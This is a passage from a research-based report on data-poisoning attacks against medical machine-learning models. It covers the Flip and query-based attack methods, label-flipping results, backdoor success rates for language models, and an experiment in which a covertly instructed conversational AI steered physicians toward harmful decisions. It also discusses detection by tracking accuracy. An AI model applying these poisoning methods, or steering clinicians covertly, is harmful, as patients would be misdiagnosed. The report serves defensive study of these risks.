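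Müller and colleagues designed an attack called Flip, which avoids the problem by copying attributes from real people. The attacker does not know what kind of model he is attacking and cannot query it. He has only a substitute dataset from the same field and a permitted range for the value the model predicts, which keeps him from entering a dose that would immediately arouse suspicion.

For each substitute record, the attacker measures the distance from the dose to the farther end of the permitted range. If doses from 0 to 100 are permitted, that distance is 90 for a patient on 10, 80 for a patient on 80, and only 55 for a patient on 45. He keeps the records with the largest distances and changes each dose to the value at the farther end. The patient on 10 now appears to need 100, while everything else in the record is genuine.

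They tested Flip on 26 datasets, of which only the warfarin data were plainly medical. The others included house prices, aircraft controls and the strength of concrete. The researchers used a random quarter of each dataset as the attacker's substitute data, trained seven types of model on most of the remainder, and kept some records for testing. With 4% poison, the mean squared error of most models doubled. Flip consistently did more damage than StatP over all the datasets.

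The warfarin tests used a poisoning rate of only 2% and counted a dose as acceptable if it was within 20% of the correct one. The average errors below are presumably in milligrams per week, the unit used in the earlier study.

| Model | Average error, clean data | Average error, 2% poison | Fall in acceptable doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 8.49 | 10.99 | 22% |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 11% |
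| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | 14% |
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | none |

Across all seven models, the median error rose from 8.49 to 11.07, and the median fall in acceptable doses was 21%. Huber regression barely changed because it limits the influence of records that lie far from its predictions. But when Jagielski and colleagues used it to defend against a different attack, OptP, on the house data, its error was more than three times that of undefended ridge regression.

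Müller and colleagues chose a poisoning rate of 2% because 59 contributors had supplied the warfarin data, an average of 1.7% each. The rate is therefore realistic, but the substitute data were probably better than an average contributor's would be. The attacker in the experiment had about 1,380 records, drawn at random from the same dataset as the training set, while an average contributor would have about 94. To make up 2% of the training set, such a contributor would need around 66 false records, so he would have to use most of his patients, including many whose doses he could not change much. His patients might also differ from everyone else's in age, ancestry or other illnesses.

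Both papers call their attacks black-box but use the term differently. In Jagielski and colleagues' black-box tests, the attacker lacks the training data but knows the learning algorithm. In the later paper, the attacker knows neither, which is closer to the usual meaning.

### Starting from the model's answers

An attacker may have neither statistics nor substitute records. *Cybersecurity of AI medical devices* (Biasin, Kamenjašević and Ludvigsen, 2023) describes the attack by Mozaffari Kermani and colleagues as two algorithms that add records to a dataset the attacker either knows or has derived. Without data access, the attacker builds an artificial dataset from the target model's answers.

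To poison a thyroid model, an attacker could generate artificial patients at random, within limits from a medical textbook, run the model on each, and keep those it classifies as hypothyroid. If the model classified 2% of them that way, he would need about 5,000 queries to collect 100. He could save effort by starting from one patient classified as hypothyroid and changing the values a little at a time. He would then label the collected patients "normal" and add them to the training data.

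The attacker can do this only if a model already exists and he can query it, so it suits an evolving dataset, not one a hospital is still collecting for its first model. Limiting the number of queries, or having somebody read the query log, would also make this harder.

The attacker can learn from the model's answers where it draws the line between diagnoses, but not how many real patients are on either side. A decision tree will classify even impossible patients, such as a pregnant man, so the attacker may fill his artificial dataset with people who do not exist and miss the groups where most genuine hypothyroid patients are. He also cannot estimate how many false records he needs, because he does not know the size of the training set or of its classes. A published table of patient characteristics would help with both problems, and someone with real records could also see which values occur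 together. As expected, the attack is less effective without these sources.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In several newer experiments, the attacker doesn't know the model but has some or all of the data. In *CatBack* (2025), the attacker designs a backdoor using his own model and releases a poisoned dataset, on which someone else trains a different type of model. Its five datasets covered subjects such as forests, bank marketing and credit card fraud, but not medicine. Research on poisoning regression models also continues, for example in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026).

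*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) describes an attack on models that generate artificial data, which developers increasingly use in fields such as medical imaging. The attacker needs access to only part of the training data and aims to change how strongly two chosen features are associated. A table listing each feature's mean or percentage separately would be of little help in planning this, because it doesn't show how strongly the features are already associated.

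*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) comes closer to measuring what statistics leave out. The researchers calculated class means and covariances from a set of photographs and generated an artificial dataset with the same statistics. They trained logistic regression on the real and the artificial data, with the same backdoor attack, and repeated the experiment 25 times. Their purpose was to study backdoors, not to restrict what the attacker knew. A similar comparison for diagnosis could give one attacker the full records and another only a published table of patient characteristics, without covariances. It would then measure how many more false records the second attacker needs to cause the same number of missed diagnoses.

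## How much damage did poisoning do in experiments?

Mozaffari Kermani and colleagues tried their attack on six learning algorithms and five healthcare datasets, and report that it worked. The abstract doesn't include the names of the algorithms or datasets, and it has no dataset sizes, poisoning rates or error figures for hypothyroidism or any other disease. The full article, with its tables, is available only to IEEE subscribers. The abstract therefore supports the general claim that invented records can harm several kinds of model, but not any particular number of missed diagnoses.

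Most of the later researchers who published figures flipped existing labels instead of inventing patients. Flipping one label has roughly the same effect as adding two records if both attacks target the same patients. But many of the researchers did not target specific patients, which probably matters more than whether they flipped labels or added records.

### Random flips in intensive care records

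A 2024 survey of healthcare AI security also reports its own experiment on MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive care stays from 2001 to 2012. Six models were trained to predict from a patient's first 48 hours whether the patient would survive. Randomly chosen labels in the training data were flipped, so that some survivors were labelled as deaths and vice versa, and each trial was run five times. The table gives accuracy on test patients.

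| Labels flipped | Decision tree | Random forest | Boosted trees | Neural network | SVM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.5% | 91.2% | 90.4% | 89.8% | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| 5% | 82.3% | 91.1% | 90.2% | 89.0% | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| 10% | 77.6% | 90.6% | 90.2% | 87.5% | 88.5% | 88.4% |
| 30% | 62.8% | 81.2% | 86.3% | 80.9% | 87.2% | 83.7% |
| 50% | 48.2% | 42.0% | 20.3% | 42.3% | 11.5% | 19.1% |

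At 10%, the decision tree had lost almost nine percentage points, and none of the other models had lost more than 2.3. The last row looks dramatic because half of the labels are wrong at random, so a patient is equally likely to be labelled "survived" or "died", whatever actually happened. The labels then contain no information about who died, and the models have nothing to learn from them.

The SVM's steadiness looks suspicious. It scored 88.5% on clean data and 11.5% at the highest poisoning rate, which add up to exactly 100%. This would happen if 88.5% of the test patients survived and the model predicted survival for everyone before the attack and death for everyone after it. Logistic regression also scored 88.5% on clean data, so it may have behaved in much the same way. A model that finds no dying patients on clean data has no sensitivity to lose, so its constant accuracy would not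 be resistance in any useful sense. The published table gives only accuracy, which is not enough to tell whether this happened.

Random errors also did little harm to a model that outlines organs on CT scans of the abdomen. When the same team corrupted half of the outlined area in 10% of the training scans, the overlap between the model's outlines and the correct ones fell from 0.91 to 0.88, on a scale from 0 to 1.

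An older test gave a different ranking of the models. *Adversarial Attacks to Machine Learning-Based Smart Healthcare Systems* (2020) describes an attacker who alters the recorded status of 10%, 20% or 30% of the patients in the training data. At 30%, the random forest's accuracy dropped by about 2%, from 95.37%, while logistic regression's dropped by about 28%. At the same rate in the MIMIC-III test, the forest lost twice as many points as logistic regression. The rankings may differ because the attacker in the 2020 paper can study the model before altering the data, so the alterations may not have been random.

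### Why scattered errors cancel out

A nearest-neighbour model that takes a vote among several similar patients shows why random flips do so little at first. Suppose there are two diagnoses, all the patients similar to a new one have the same true diagnosis, and the attacker flips a share r of all labels at random. A model that copies the single nearest patient will be wrong with probability r. A model that takes a vote among three patients is wrong only if at least two of them have flipped labels, which has the probability

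3r²(1 − r) + r³.

With more voters, the flips have to coincide more often to change the result.

| Labels flipped | Errors, 1 neighbour | Errors, 3 neighbours | Errors, 15 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | less than 0.01% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 30% | 21.6% | 5.0% |
| 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Real patients who are similar can have different diseases, but the pattern in the last column resembles what happened to most of the MIMIC-III models, which hardly changed for a long time and then collapsed.

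The decision tree is closer to the first column. A tree that may grow without limit keeps splitting until every final group has a single label, so it can give a mislabelled patient a group of his own, and anyone who later lands in that group gets the wrong answer. If the MIMIC-III tree in effect copied one patient's label each time, 10% random flips should have reduced its accuracy to

0.865 × 0.9 + 0.135 × 0.1 = 79.2%,

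where the second term covers the cases in which a flip happens to correct an error. The measured accuracy was 77.6%. At 30% the same calculation gives 64.6%, and the measured accuracy was 62.8%. The match is close enough to suggest that the researchers let the tree grow freely, and that a limit on its size would have made it steadier. A random forest avoids much of the problem because it trains many trees on different samples of the records and combines their answers.

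Learning algorithms have to cope with some random error even without an attack. According to *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, as many as 30% of the labels in ordinary datasets may be wrong.

### Aiming the errors at one class

The errors cancel out only if they are scattered. In the earlier training set of 3,000 patients, flipping 10% of all labels at random changes 300 records, but only about five of these are in the group of 50 similar patients. About four patients in the group lose the label "ill" and one gains it, so the number labelled "ill" falls from 40 to 37 and the model still gives the right answer. In general, random flips at a rate r leave a fraction 0.8 − 0.6r of the group labelled "ill", which stays above half until r reaches 50%. An attacker who flips only "ill" labels in this group needs just 16 flips, about 0.5% of the training set, to make the model give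 the wrong answer.

Researchers who aimed label flips at clusters of similar records, without tailoring the attack to a learning algorithm, reported up to twice the error for the same number of flips. Zhang, Umar and colleagues (2023) provide a more direct comparison in *Data Poisoning Attacks on EEG Signal-based Risk Assessment Systems*, although their data are not medical. They used 1,550 brainwave recordings from 17 people, sorted into four categories of risk that an employee might pose to an employer. In one version of the attack, they relabelled recordings from the other three categories as high-risk. In the other, they moved each chosen label to the next category, so low became normal, normal became medium, and so on. The table gives the models' accuracy when 25% of the training labels were false.

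| Model | No flips | Flips spread over all categories | Flips into "high-risk" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 99.7% | 76.5% | 73.9% |
| Random forest | 91.0% | 80.0% | 61.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.7% | 68.4% | 57.4% |
| Neural network | 76.1% | 39.7% | 42.3% |

Flipping into one category did more damage to three of the four models. The difference was largest for the random forest, which lost 30 points instead of 11. At a rate of 5%, the two versions did nearly equal damage.

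AdaBoost, a method that builds a series of small models, each focused on the errors of those before it, lost about as much accuracy in both versions of the attack, but it made different kinds of errors. After the flips into "high-risk", its average sensitivity across the four categories was 75%, and its average precision (the share of the answers naming a category that are correct) was 62%. A model that classified one whole category as high-risk and got everything else right would score 75% and 62.5%, so the attack seems to have made AdaBoost misclassify almost all of one category. In the other version, both averages were close to 76%, which fits errors spread over all four categories. If the categories were diseases, the first model would miss nearly every case of one disease, while the second would miss about a quarter of the cases of each.

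The neural network's result is harder to interpret. In both versions, it fell from 76.1% to 43.6% with only 5% of labels flipped, then changed little up to 25%. Unstable training could explain this as well as poisoning could, and the paper reports no repeated runs, which would help to tell the two apart.

### Poisoned hospitals in a heart rhythm model

Several hospitals can train a model together without sharing their records. Each hospital runs the first layers of a neural network on its own patients, and a central server runs the remaining layers and combines what the hospitals have learned. *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning* (Zahir-Ismail and Shukla, 2025) tested what happens when some participants poison their own data. The experiment simulated five sites with equal shares of the training data. It used 26,490 samples from 48 heart recordings, divided into one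 class of normal heartbeats and four classes of abnormal ones.

In the most damaging attack, a malicious site gave all its heartbeats the same label, although the researchers call the attack untargeted. With two malicious sites out of five, the model's accuracy fell from 88.87% to 33.87%. When each site ran three layers of the network instead of two, accuracy fell from 88.89% to 26.50%.

The collapse was larger than the share of wrong labels would suggest. At least 60% of the training labels for every kind of heartbeat were still correct, so a model trained on the pooled records should still have been mostly right. The server, however, combines the parameters each site has learned instead of their records, and two sites that both push the model towards a single answer may distort it more than their share of the data would. This explanation is a guess, since the paper does not test it.

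One malicious site did much less damage. Accuracy fell by two points, to 86.99%, with two layers at each site, and by 14 points, to 75.00%, with three. A hospital joining the project might not know about this design choice.

The researchers also tested a narrower attack, in which the malicious sites relabelled only the kind of heartbeat that the model recognised best. With two such sites, accuracy fell to 83.19% or 82.62%, depending on the number of layers. These figures cover all five kinds of heartbeat, so they can understate the damage to the attacked kind. If the five kinds were equally common, only 8% of all training labels would be false. If all the additional errors also fell on the attacked kind, a 5.7-point loss in accuracy would mean that the model newly misclassified more than a quarter of those heartbeats.

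The researchers split the samples at random into a training half and a test half, so heartbeats from the same recording could appear in both. This probably makes the model look better than it is. A model tested on new patients might start from a lower accuracy and respond differently to poisoning.

### Which algorithms resist better?

The random forest has held up best against random label flips. *Deep Behavioral Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms Against Data Poisoning*, a March 2024 preprint by Paracha, Arshad and colleagues, compared six algorithms on non-medical network traffic data. When 15% of the labels in one dataset were flipped, the decision tree's accuracy fell by about 15% and the forest's by 8.5%. This agrees with the MIMIC-III results and with the idea that combining trees cancels their individual errors.

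Combining decision trees gives only limited protection against flipped labels. *Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System* (2022) used data from wearable sensors to recognise what people were doing, which is not a diagnostic task. Flipping 1% of labels barely affected any of its four models. At 5%, the random forest and XGBoost, another method that combines trees, still performed well, but at 15% their advantage over the other two models had almost disappeared.

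The ranking also changes with the kind of attack. In *Outlier-Oriented Poisoning Attack*, Paracha, Arshad and colleagues (2024) flipped the labels of the records farthest from the boundaries between classes. The attacker knows the dataset but not the model's settings, so he trains stand-in models to find those records. Of the three datasets used, only ISIC, with 603 records of skin lesions, is medical. The others contain measurements of iris flowers and images of handwritten digits.

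On the flower data, with 15% of labels flipped, naive Bayes lost 56 points of accuracy, nearest neighbour 23, the random forest 18 and the decision tree 12. This experiment used Gaussian naive Bayes, which describes each class by the average and spread of its measurements, and distant values can change both greatly. Naive Bayes looked hard to poison in the earlier thyroid disease example, where the attacker needed 355 false records, but the two signs of disease in that example could only be present or absent.

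Suppose 50 healthy people have a mean TSH of 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and hypothyroid patients have a mean of 40 with a standard deviation of 10. If the attacker relabels eight patients with a TSH of 40 as healthy, the mean for "healthy" rises from 2 to 7.2 and the standard deviation from 1 to 13. The bell curve for healthy people becomes wide enough to cover many ill ones, and the TSH level above which the model predicts hypothyroidism rises from about 6 to about 25. A decision tree checks only whether a value is above or below a threshold, so false records that lie further from the healthy values give the attacker no extra influence.

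A nearest-neighbour model loses less accuracy to flipped labels when it uses more neighbours, as the calculation for random flips suggests. With 20% of the flower labels flipped, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 78.9% with three neighbours, but only from 97.4% to 94.6% with 15. With 25% of the digit labels flipped, the losses were about 13 and 9 points. On the skin lesions, the two losses differed by less than a point. Using more neighbours has a drawback, though, because a rare disease with only seven similar cases in the training set could never win a vote among 15.

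These rankings rest on very few flowers. The losses at 15% are almost exactly 32/57, 13/57, 10/57 and 7/57, which suggests a test set of 57 flowers. If so, the losses of the random forest and the decision tree differed by three flowers. Naive Bayes also lost less with more poison, 37 points at 25% compared with 56 at 15%, which suggests that the damage depended a lot on which records the attack happened to change.

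On the skin lesions, the order was different again. At 25% poisoning, the random forest's accuracy fell from 87% to about 61%, while the decision tree's fell by about 18 points. Paracha and colleagues list only three trees for their stand-in forest. If the forest under attack was equally small, it could do little to average out errors, and a normal forest with a hundred or more trees might have done better.

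Label flips also distorted the rarest class in the skin lesion data. That class made up about 2% of the clean training records but about 7% after the team flipped 15% of the labels, so at least 60% of the records with that label were false, even allowing for rounding. Most of the false labels presumably came from the most common class, which shrank from 76% to 64% of the records. Paracha and colleagues conclude that imbalance between classes can make poisoning worse, which seems right because mislabelled records from a large class can outnumber the true records in a small one.

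They also conclude that models with more classes lose less accuracy, but the evidence for this is weaker. The digits dataset has the most classes and is also by far the largest, with 70,000 images, so its size or the clarity of its images could explain the result equally well.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

A poisoning rate of 20% can describe quite different attacks. In the MIMIC-III test, the rate was the share of labels that the researchers flipped. In the heart rhythm test, the natural figure to quote is the share of malicious sites, but if those sites relabel only one kind of heartbeat, the share of false records is far smaller. The counting argument depends on how many false records fall among the patients whose diagnosis the attacker wants to change, and neither rate measures that. It would help if researchers reported the poisoning rate within the attacked class as well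 as overall, along with the sensitivity for that class before and after the attack.

Most of these poisoning rates are too high to be realistic in a hospital. An attacker who flipped 25% of the labels in a large training set would have to change thousands of diagnoses, and somebody would probably notice. The low rates at which random flips achieved nothing are more realistic, but a competent attacker would not flip labels at random. These clinical tests did not include the most relevant attack, which would poison at a rate of around 1% and target a single diagnosis. In the warfarin study by Müller and colleagues, well-chosen poisoned records did considerable harm at a rate of 2%, but the harm was to predicted doses rather than diagnoses.

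None of these later experiments repeats the procedure from 2014, though doing so would be easy because the thyroid files are public and the older algorithms train in seconds. Paracha and colleagues published the code for their network traffic tests, and *Prevention of Data Poisonous Threats on Machine Learning Models in e-Health* (Alruwaili and Moulahi, 2025) provides a public repository of its experiments, which makes both studies easier to check.

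In January 2026, Abtahi and colleagues collected laboratory results for newer kinds of model, including language models and networks that analyse medical images. For language models with up to 13 billion parameters, they list success rates of 60% to 80% with 250 to 500 poisoned samples. A success rate measures how often an attack achieves its aim, so it cannot be compared with a loss of accuracy. Many of the tests used general collections of text and photographs, so it is unclear how a model trained on hospital records would respond.

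## What do false diagnoses from a poisoned model do to patients?

A wrong diagnosis from a poisoned model harms a patient in the same ways as any other wrong diagnosis. Ill patients classified as healthy may go without treatment, and healthy patients classified as ill may have tests and take drugs they don't need. Poisoning mainly affects how many patients are misdiagnosed, because the model repeats the error for everyone whose records resemble the false ones.

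Suppose a hospital uses a model on 10,000 patients, 500 of whom are ill. The clean model has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. An attacker then reduces the sensitivity to 70% without changing the specificity.

| | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 475 | 350 |
| Ill patients missed | 25 | 150 |
| Healthy patients classified as ill | 475 | 475 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 93.75% |
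| Ill patients among those cleared | 1 in 362 | 1 in 61 |

The model now misses six times as many ill patients, but its accuracy has dropped by only 1.25 points. A single doctor would see even less of the change. If 50 doctors shared these patients equally, each would have about three missed cases among roughly 180 people the model had cleared. Before the attack, half the doctors would have had one missed case each.

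An attack could instead cause 125 additional false alarms by lowering specificity from 95% to about 93.7%. Accuracy would again drop by 1.25 points, because a false alarm lowers it as much as a missed illness does. Patients would usually consider one of these errors worse than the other, although this depends on the disease.

### Missed diagnoses

A woman with hypothyroidism might go to her doctor because she is tired, gaining weight and always cold. If the model classifies her as normal, the doctor may blame stress, depression or the menopause and treat her for that instead. Over the following months her cholesterol may rise and her heart may pump less well. Most of this improves once she starts the usual treatment, a daily thyroxine tablet, so a short delay is usually unpleasant but not disastrous. Delay is more dangerous in pregnancy, because untreated hypothyroidism raises the risk of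 miscarriage and can impair the development of the baby's brain. In rare cases, mostly among older people with severe disease, body temperature drops and breathing slows so much that the patient dies.

A delay in treatment is harder to make up for in breast cancer. If a model that reads mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) misses a woman's small tumour, she will normally not return until her next screening, which may be one to three years away depending on the country. The tumour may spread in the meantime. She may then need chemotherapy she could have avoided, or doctors may no longer be able to cure her. If she finds a lump herself, she may also put off seeing a doctor because her recent mammogram was reported clear.

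*Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, an interview study about software that reads recordings of the heart's electrical activity, warns that a false negative could delay treatment of a time-sensitive disease. It also concludes that overall accuracy is not enough to judge such software, and that tests should cover rare conditions and clinically important groups of patients.

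### False alarms

If the model classifies someone with a healthy thyroid as hypothyroid, that person may start taking thyroxine they don't need. Too much thyroid hormone can cause an irregular heartbeat and thin the bones, particularly in older people. Treatment is usually lifelong, so the mistake could last for years unless a doctor questions the diagnosis. If the patient came in because of tiredness, the real cause of the tiredness also remains untreated.

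After a false alarm on a mammogram, the hospital calls the woman back for more images and perhaps a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a tissue sample. For most women, these tests rule out cancer after days or weeks of fear. A woman is unlikely to have surgery or chemotherapy for a cancer she does not have unless the biopsy result is wrong too, which might happen if the hospital also used a poisoned model to read the tissue samples.

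The interview study lists similar consequences for heart recordings, namely unnecessary alarm, investigations, monitoring or admission to hospital. Other patients then have to wait longer for the same scanners and beds.

### Loss of trust

Mozaffari Kermani and colleagues warn that a missed diagnosis may threaten the patient's life, and that a false one may distress the patient and lead users to abandon the entire system. They say both kinds of error lead to distrust.

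Abandoning the system could do more harm than the false records did. Suppose doctors working without the model would find 425 of the 500 ill patients, while the clean model would find 475. If the hospital discovered the attack and never used such a model again, 50 more people would go undiagnosed in every later group of 10,000, even if the attacker did nothing further. Removing the false records and retraining would be better, but doctors and patients may not believe that the new model is safe.

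Patients may also lose trust in a doctor who corrects the model. MDLinx's *AI disagreement may shake patients' trust in doctors* describes an experiment in which participants consulted a simulated doctor and saw whether an AI chatbot agreed with its recommendation. When the chatbot disagreed, the doctor seemed lazier and the medicine more uncertain, but only to participants who found the doctor humanlike. The doctor was itself an AI, so the result may not apply to a real doctor the patient has known for years.

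All this assumes that somebody notices the errors. Until then, doctors are more likely to trust the model too much.

### Would doctors catch the errors?

Doctors can catch false alarms more easily than missed diagnoses. A false alarm leads to more tests, which often expose it, whereas an all-clear tends to end the testing. In the example, doctors would have to recheck 9,175 cleared patients to find the 150 who are ill.

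Some errors are also easier to check than others. A hypothyroid patient's high TSH is usually printed on the laboratory report, where a doctor can see that a diagnosis of "normal" doesn't fit. To check a model's answer on a mammogram, a radiologist has to read the whole image again. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review about medical education, reports that people are more likely to defer to an algorithm when its answer is harder to verify. Poisoning would therefore probably do more lasting damage in cancer screening than in thyroid testing.

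Researchers have tested how doctors respond to wrong advice by giving them advice with deliberate errors. They did not poison any training data in the experiments below, but a doctor who sees a wrong answer usually can't tell what caused it.

The closest match to a poisoned screening model is in a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Users would have a similar experience with an evolving model that somebody poisoned after a good first year.

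| Radiologists | Correct ratings, correct suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If doctors corrected the 150 missed diagnoses in the example at these rates, very experienced doctors would leave 82 patients undiagnosed and inexperienced doctors would leave 120. This is a rough illustration, because a wrong rating on the radiologists' scale does not always mean a missed cancer. The error rates also differ. After the first 10 suggestions in the experiment, 30% were wrong, while the poisoned model in the example is wrong for 6.25% of patients. Rarer errors might be harder to notice, since doctors would have more reason to trust the model.

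A larger study found a less extreme effect. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a test by Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 American clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were 11.3 percentage points less accurate when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI than when they worked alone. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used recovered little of the loss.

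Training physicians to use AI does not seem to be enough either. In a trial in Lahore, also described by Bihorac, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases. Those whose AI gave wrong suggestions in three cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who got accurate suggestions in all six scored 84.9%. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases were about 23 percentage points lower. The physicians were free to ignore the AI, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that only about 70% consulted it, so the effect on those who did may have been larger.

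In an October 2026 preprint, *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues asked 225 physicians from 42 countries to make decisions about cases in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. All the physicians worked in this field. Each used the same conversational model under two sets of hidden instructions, one to steer them towards correct options and one to steer them towards harmful ones.

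The harmful instructions raised the share of harmful decisions from 2% to 49% and reduced the share of correct decisions from 83% to 25%. Of the 225 physicians, 190 made at least one harmful decision with the adversarial AI, and 141 of those 190 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

A poisoned thyroid model would probably mislead fewer doctors than the experiment did, because it gives an answer without any supporting argument. The experiment is more relevant to language models that discuss a case with the doctor. It also shows that doctors may fail to report an attack even after repeatedly seeing deliberately wrong advice.

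The evidence is mixed on whether experience protects clinicians from being misled. It helped in the mammogram study. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave written breast-imaging cases to 20 trainee radiologists and found that more training had a marked protective effect. Barrit and colleagues found no clear protection. The results may differ because an experienced radiologist can often recognise a suspicious image at a glance, whereas a persuasive argument about treatment may sound reasonable even to experts.

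In a simulated intensive care unit, most of 38 specialists promptly rejected unsafe treatment recommendations from an AI, and many asked for a senior colleague's help. Plainly dangerous recommendations are probably easier to reject than a false "normal" result, which gives the doctor no reason to act.

Having doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the model's may not make them more accurate overall. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* tested this with recorded heart sounds, which one group of physicians classified as normal or abnormal before receiving the AI's recommendation. Bihorac, describing what appears to be the same experiment, reports that the AI gradually became less reliable and that going first did not improve the 48 physicians' overall accuracy. An attacker would cause a similar slow decline by adding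 a few false records before each retraining.

Even a doctor who recognises an error may hesitate to overrule the model. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who do so could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

### Laboratory findings and projected attacks

The January 2026 analysis by Abtahi and colleagues is the broadest account of what poisoning might do in healthcare. It combines results from 41 security studies published between 2019 and 2025 with eight attack scenarios of their own, so the reliability of its harm estimates depends on how well those results apply to the scenarios.

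In laboratory tests, a few hundred poisoned samples were enough to compromise a model. Attacks with 100 to 500 samples succeeded 70% to 95% of the time against the neural networks most often used on medical images. Against programs that learn by trial and error, such as an operating-room scheduler, attacks with 150 to 300 samples succeeded 65% to 80% of the time. Abtahi and colleagues conclude that the absolute number of poisoned samples matters, not their share of the training set. They reason that a model is usually trained on the same data three to five times, so it processes 250 poisoned samples a total of 750 to 1,250 times, however many clean ones there are.

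These success rates are for backdoors, and measure how often the model gives the wrong output when the input contains the trigger. This helps explain why so few false records are needed. If no genuine record contains the trigger, the model learns how to respond to it only from the false records, even if the training data also includes a million clean images.

Several of the scenarios, however, involve harm to ordinary groups of patients, who already have genuine records in the training set. In one, 250 to 300 false images among a million cause a model to miss pneumonia in a particular demographic group. If the million images included 2,000 genuine pneumonia cases from that group, adding 250 similar images labelled "healthy" would leave 89% of the labels on these images correct. Most models would still detect the pneumonia, unless the attacker could also hide a trigger in these patients' images.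 The attack is more plausible for rare cancers, where 250 false images might outnumber the genuine cases.

The table lists the eight scenarios with the paper's own estimates.

| Poisoned system | Projected harm | Estimated time to detection | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detector | Missed cases in one demographic group | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Clinical language model | Biased advice on medicines | 6–12 months | Medium |
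| Operating-room scheduler | Favouritism towards some providers | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Pathology model trained by several sites | Misclassified rare cancers | Over 1 year | Medium |
| Health records, through staged clinic visits | Errors in every model trained on them | Over 1 year, or never | Low |
| Organ allocation | Bias towards some centres or groups | 3–5 years | Low |
| Triage in a crisis | Lower priority for some groups | Over 1 year | Low |
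| Commercial model sold to 50–200 institutions | The same fault in all of them | Over 1 year | Medium |

None of the scenarios has a high confidence rating, which Abtahi and colleagues reserve for those with direct support from studies relevant to healthcare. A medium rating means that the support comes from similar studies in related fields.

The detection times come from expert judgement, according to the paper's introduction to its scenarios, although its summary of findings presents a delay of 6 to 12 months as an empirical result. Nobody poisoned a working hospital model to measure the delay. The range also fits only two of the eight scenarios, and five of the others have longer estimates. If the model in the earlier example was used on 10,000 patients a year, a delay of 6 to 12 months would mean roughly 60 to 125 additional missed diagnoses.

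Detection is still likely to be delayed. Missed cases in one demographic group can look like existing healthcare inequalities, so investigators may not suspect an attack. Abtahi and colleagues also argue that privacy laws discourage hospitals from searching for patterns across many patients' records. They describe this as a practical obstacle rather than a ban, since American and European law both allow some data processing for security.

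To shorten the delay, they propose running several different models on the same patients and having staff investigate unusual disagreements. They have not tested this and do not yet know how many false warnings it would produce.

### Real attacks

In Karolinska Institutet's interview *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), Abtahi said that such attacks are not already happening and that the paper's cases were hypothetical. The warfarin study that INSS counts as a real-world case was also only an experiment.

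A real attack would be difficult to confirm. Investigators would have to find the false records, show that these caused the misdiagnoses and rule out an honest mistake. With a commercial model, they would also need the vendor's help, and Abtahi and colleagues point out that a vendor has legal and reputational reasons to deny or conceal the problem. A hospital might replace a model that had started to miss too many diagnoses without learning why.

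## How does tracking accuracy reveal a poisoned model?

Mozaffari Kermani and colleagues proposed testing the model regularly and treating a sudden change in its results as a sign of possible poisoning. The test uses only the model's answers, so the hospital does not need to know how an attacker chose the false records or understand the learning algorithm.

### From the reference value to the alarm

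The paper's abstract does not describe the procedure. The steps below come from the same 2016 summary as the details of the attack, so the paper's procedure may differ too.

Suppose a hospital has 3,000 trusted thyroid records. It also has a trusted validation set of other patients with known diagnoses, stored where an attacker cannot change it. The hospital trains a model on the 3,000 records and tests it on the validation set. It saves two results as reference values: the share of patients the model classifies correctly, and kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

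As new records arrive, the hospital periodically (every month, for example) rebuilds the model from the updated training set, tests it on the validation set and compares both metrics with the reference values. A sudden change raises an alarm.

If the hospital tests the new model before putting it into use, a poisoned model that fails is never used on patients. The hospital can also rebuild the model more often than it replaces the one doctors use. If the dataset is fixed, rebuilding only helps detect changes to the stored copy.

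The hospital should rebuild with the same algorithm that doctors rely on, because poisoning damages some algorithms more than others. Rebuilding with a second algorithm as well may give an early warning. In the earlier comparison of three methods, the first ten false records affected the nearest-neighbour method but not the decision tree, so a nearest-neighbour model could have exposed the attack while the tree still worked normally.

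According to the abstract, the team benchmarked the countermeasures, but it gives no detection rate, no number of false alarms, and no comparison of how well the defence worked against targeted and arbitrary errors. The closest available figure is for the attack itself, which Biasin and colleagues report reduced the models' accuracy by as much as 24%. A hospital would notice a fall of that size with a validation set of only 100 patients. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would aim for a much smaller fall, so the defence's value depends largely on how small a fall it can detect.

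### Correct answers and kappa

The model in the earlier example of 10,000 patients, 500 of them ill, had an accuracy of 95%. A program that answered "healthy" for everyone would also be 95% accurate, so accuracy would not change if an attack turned the model into such a program.

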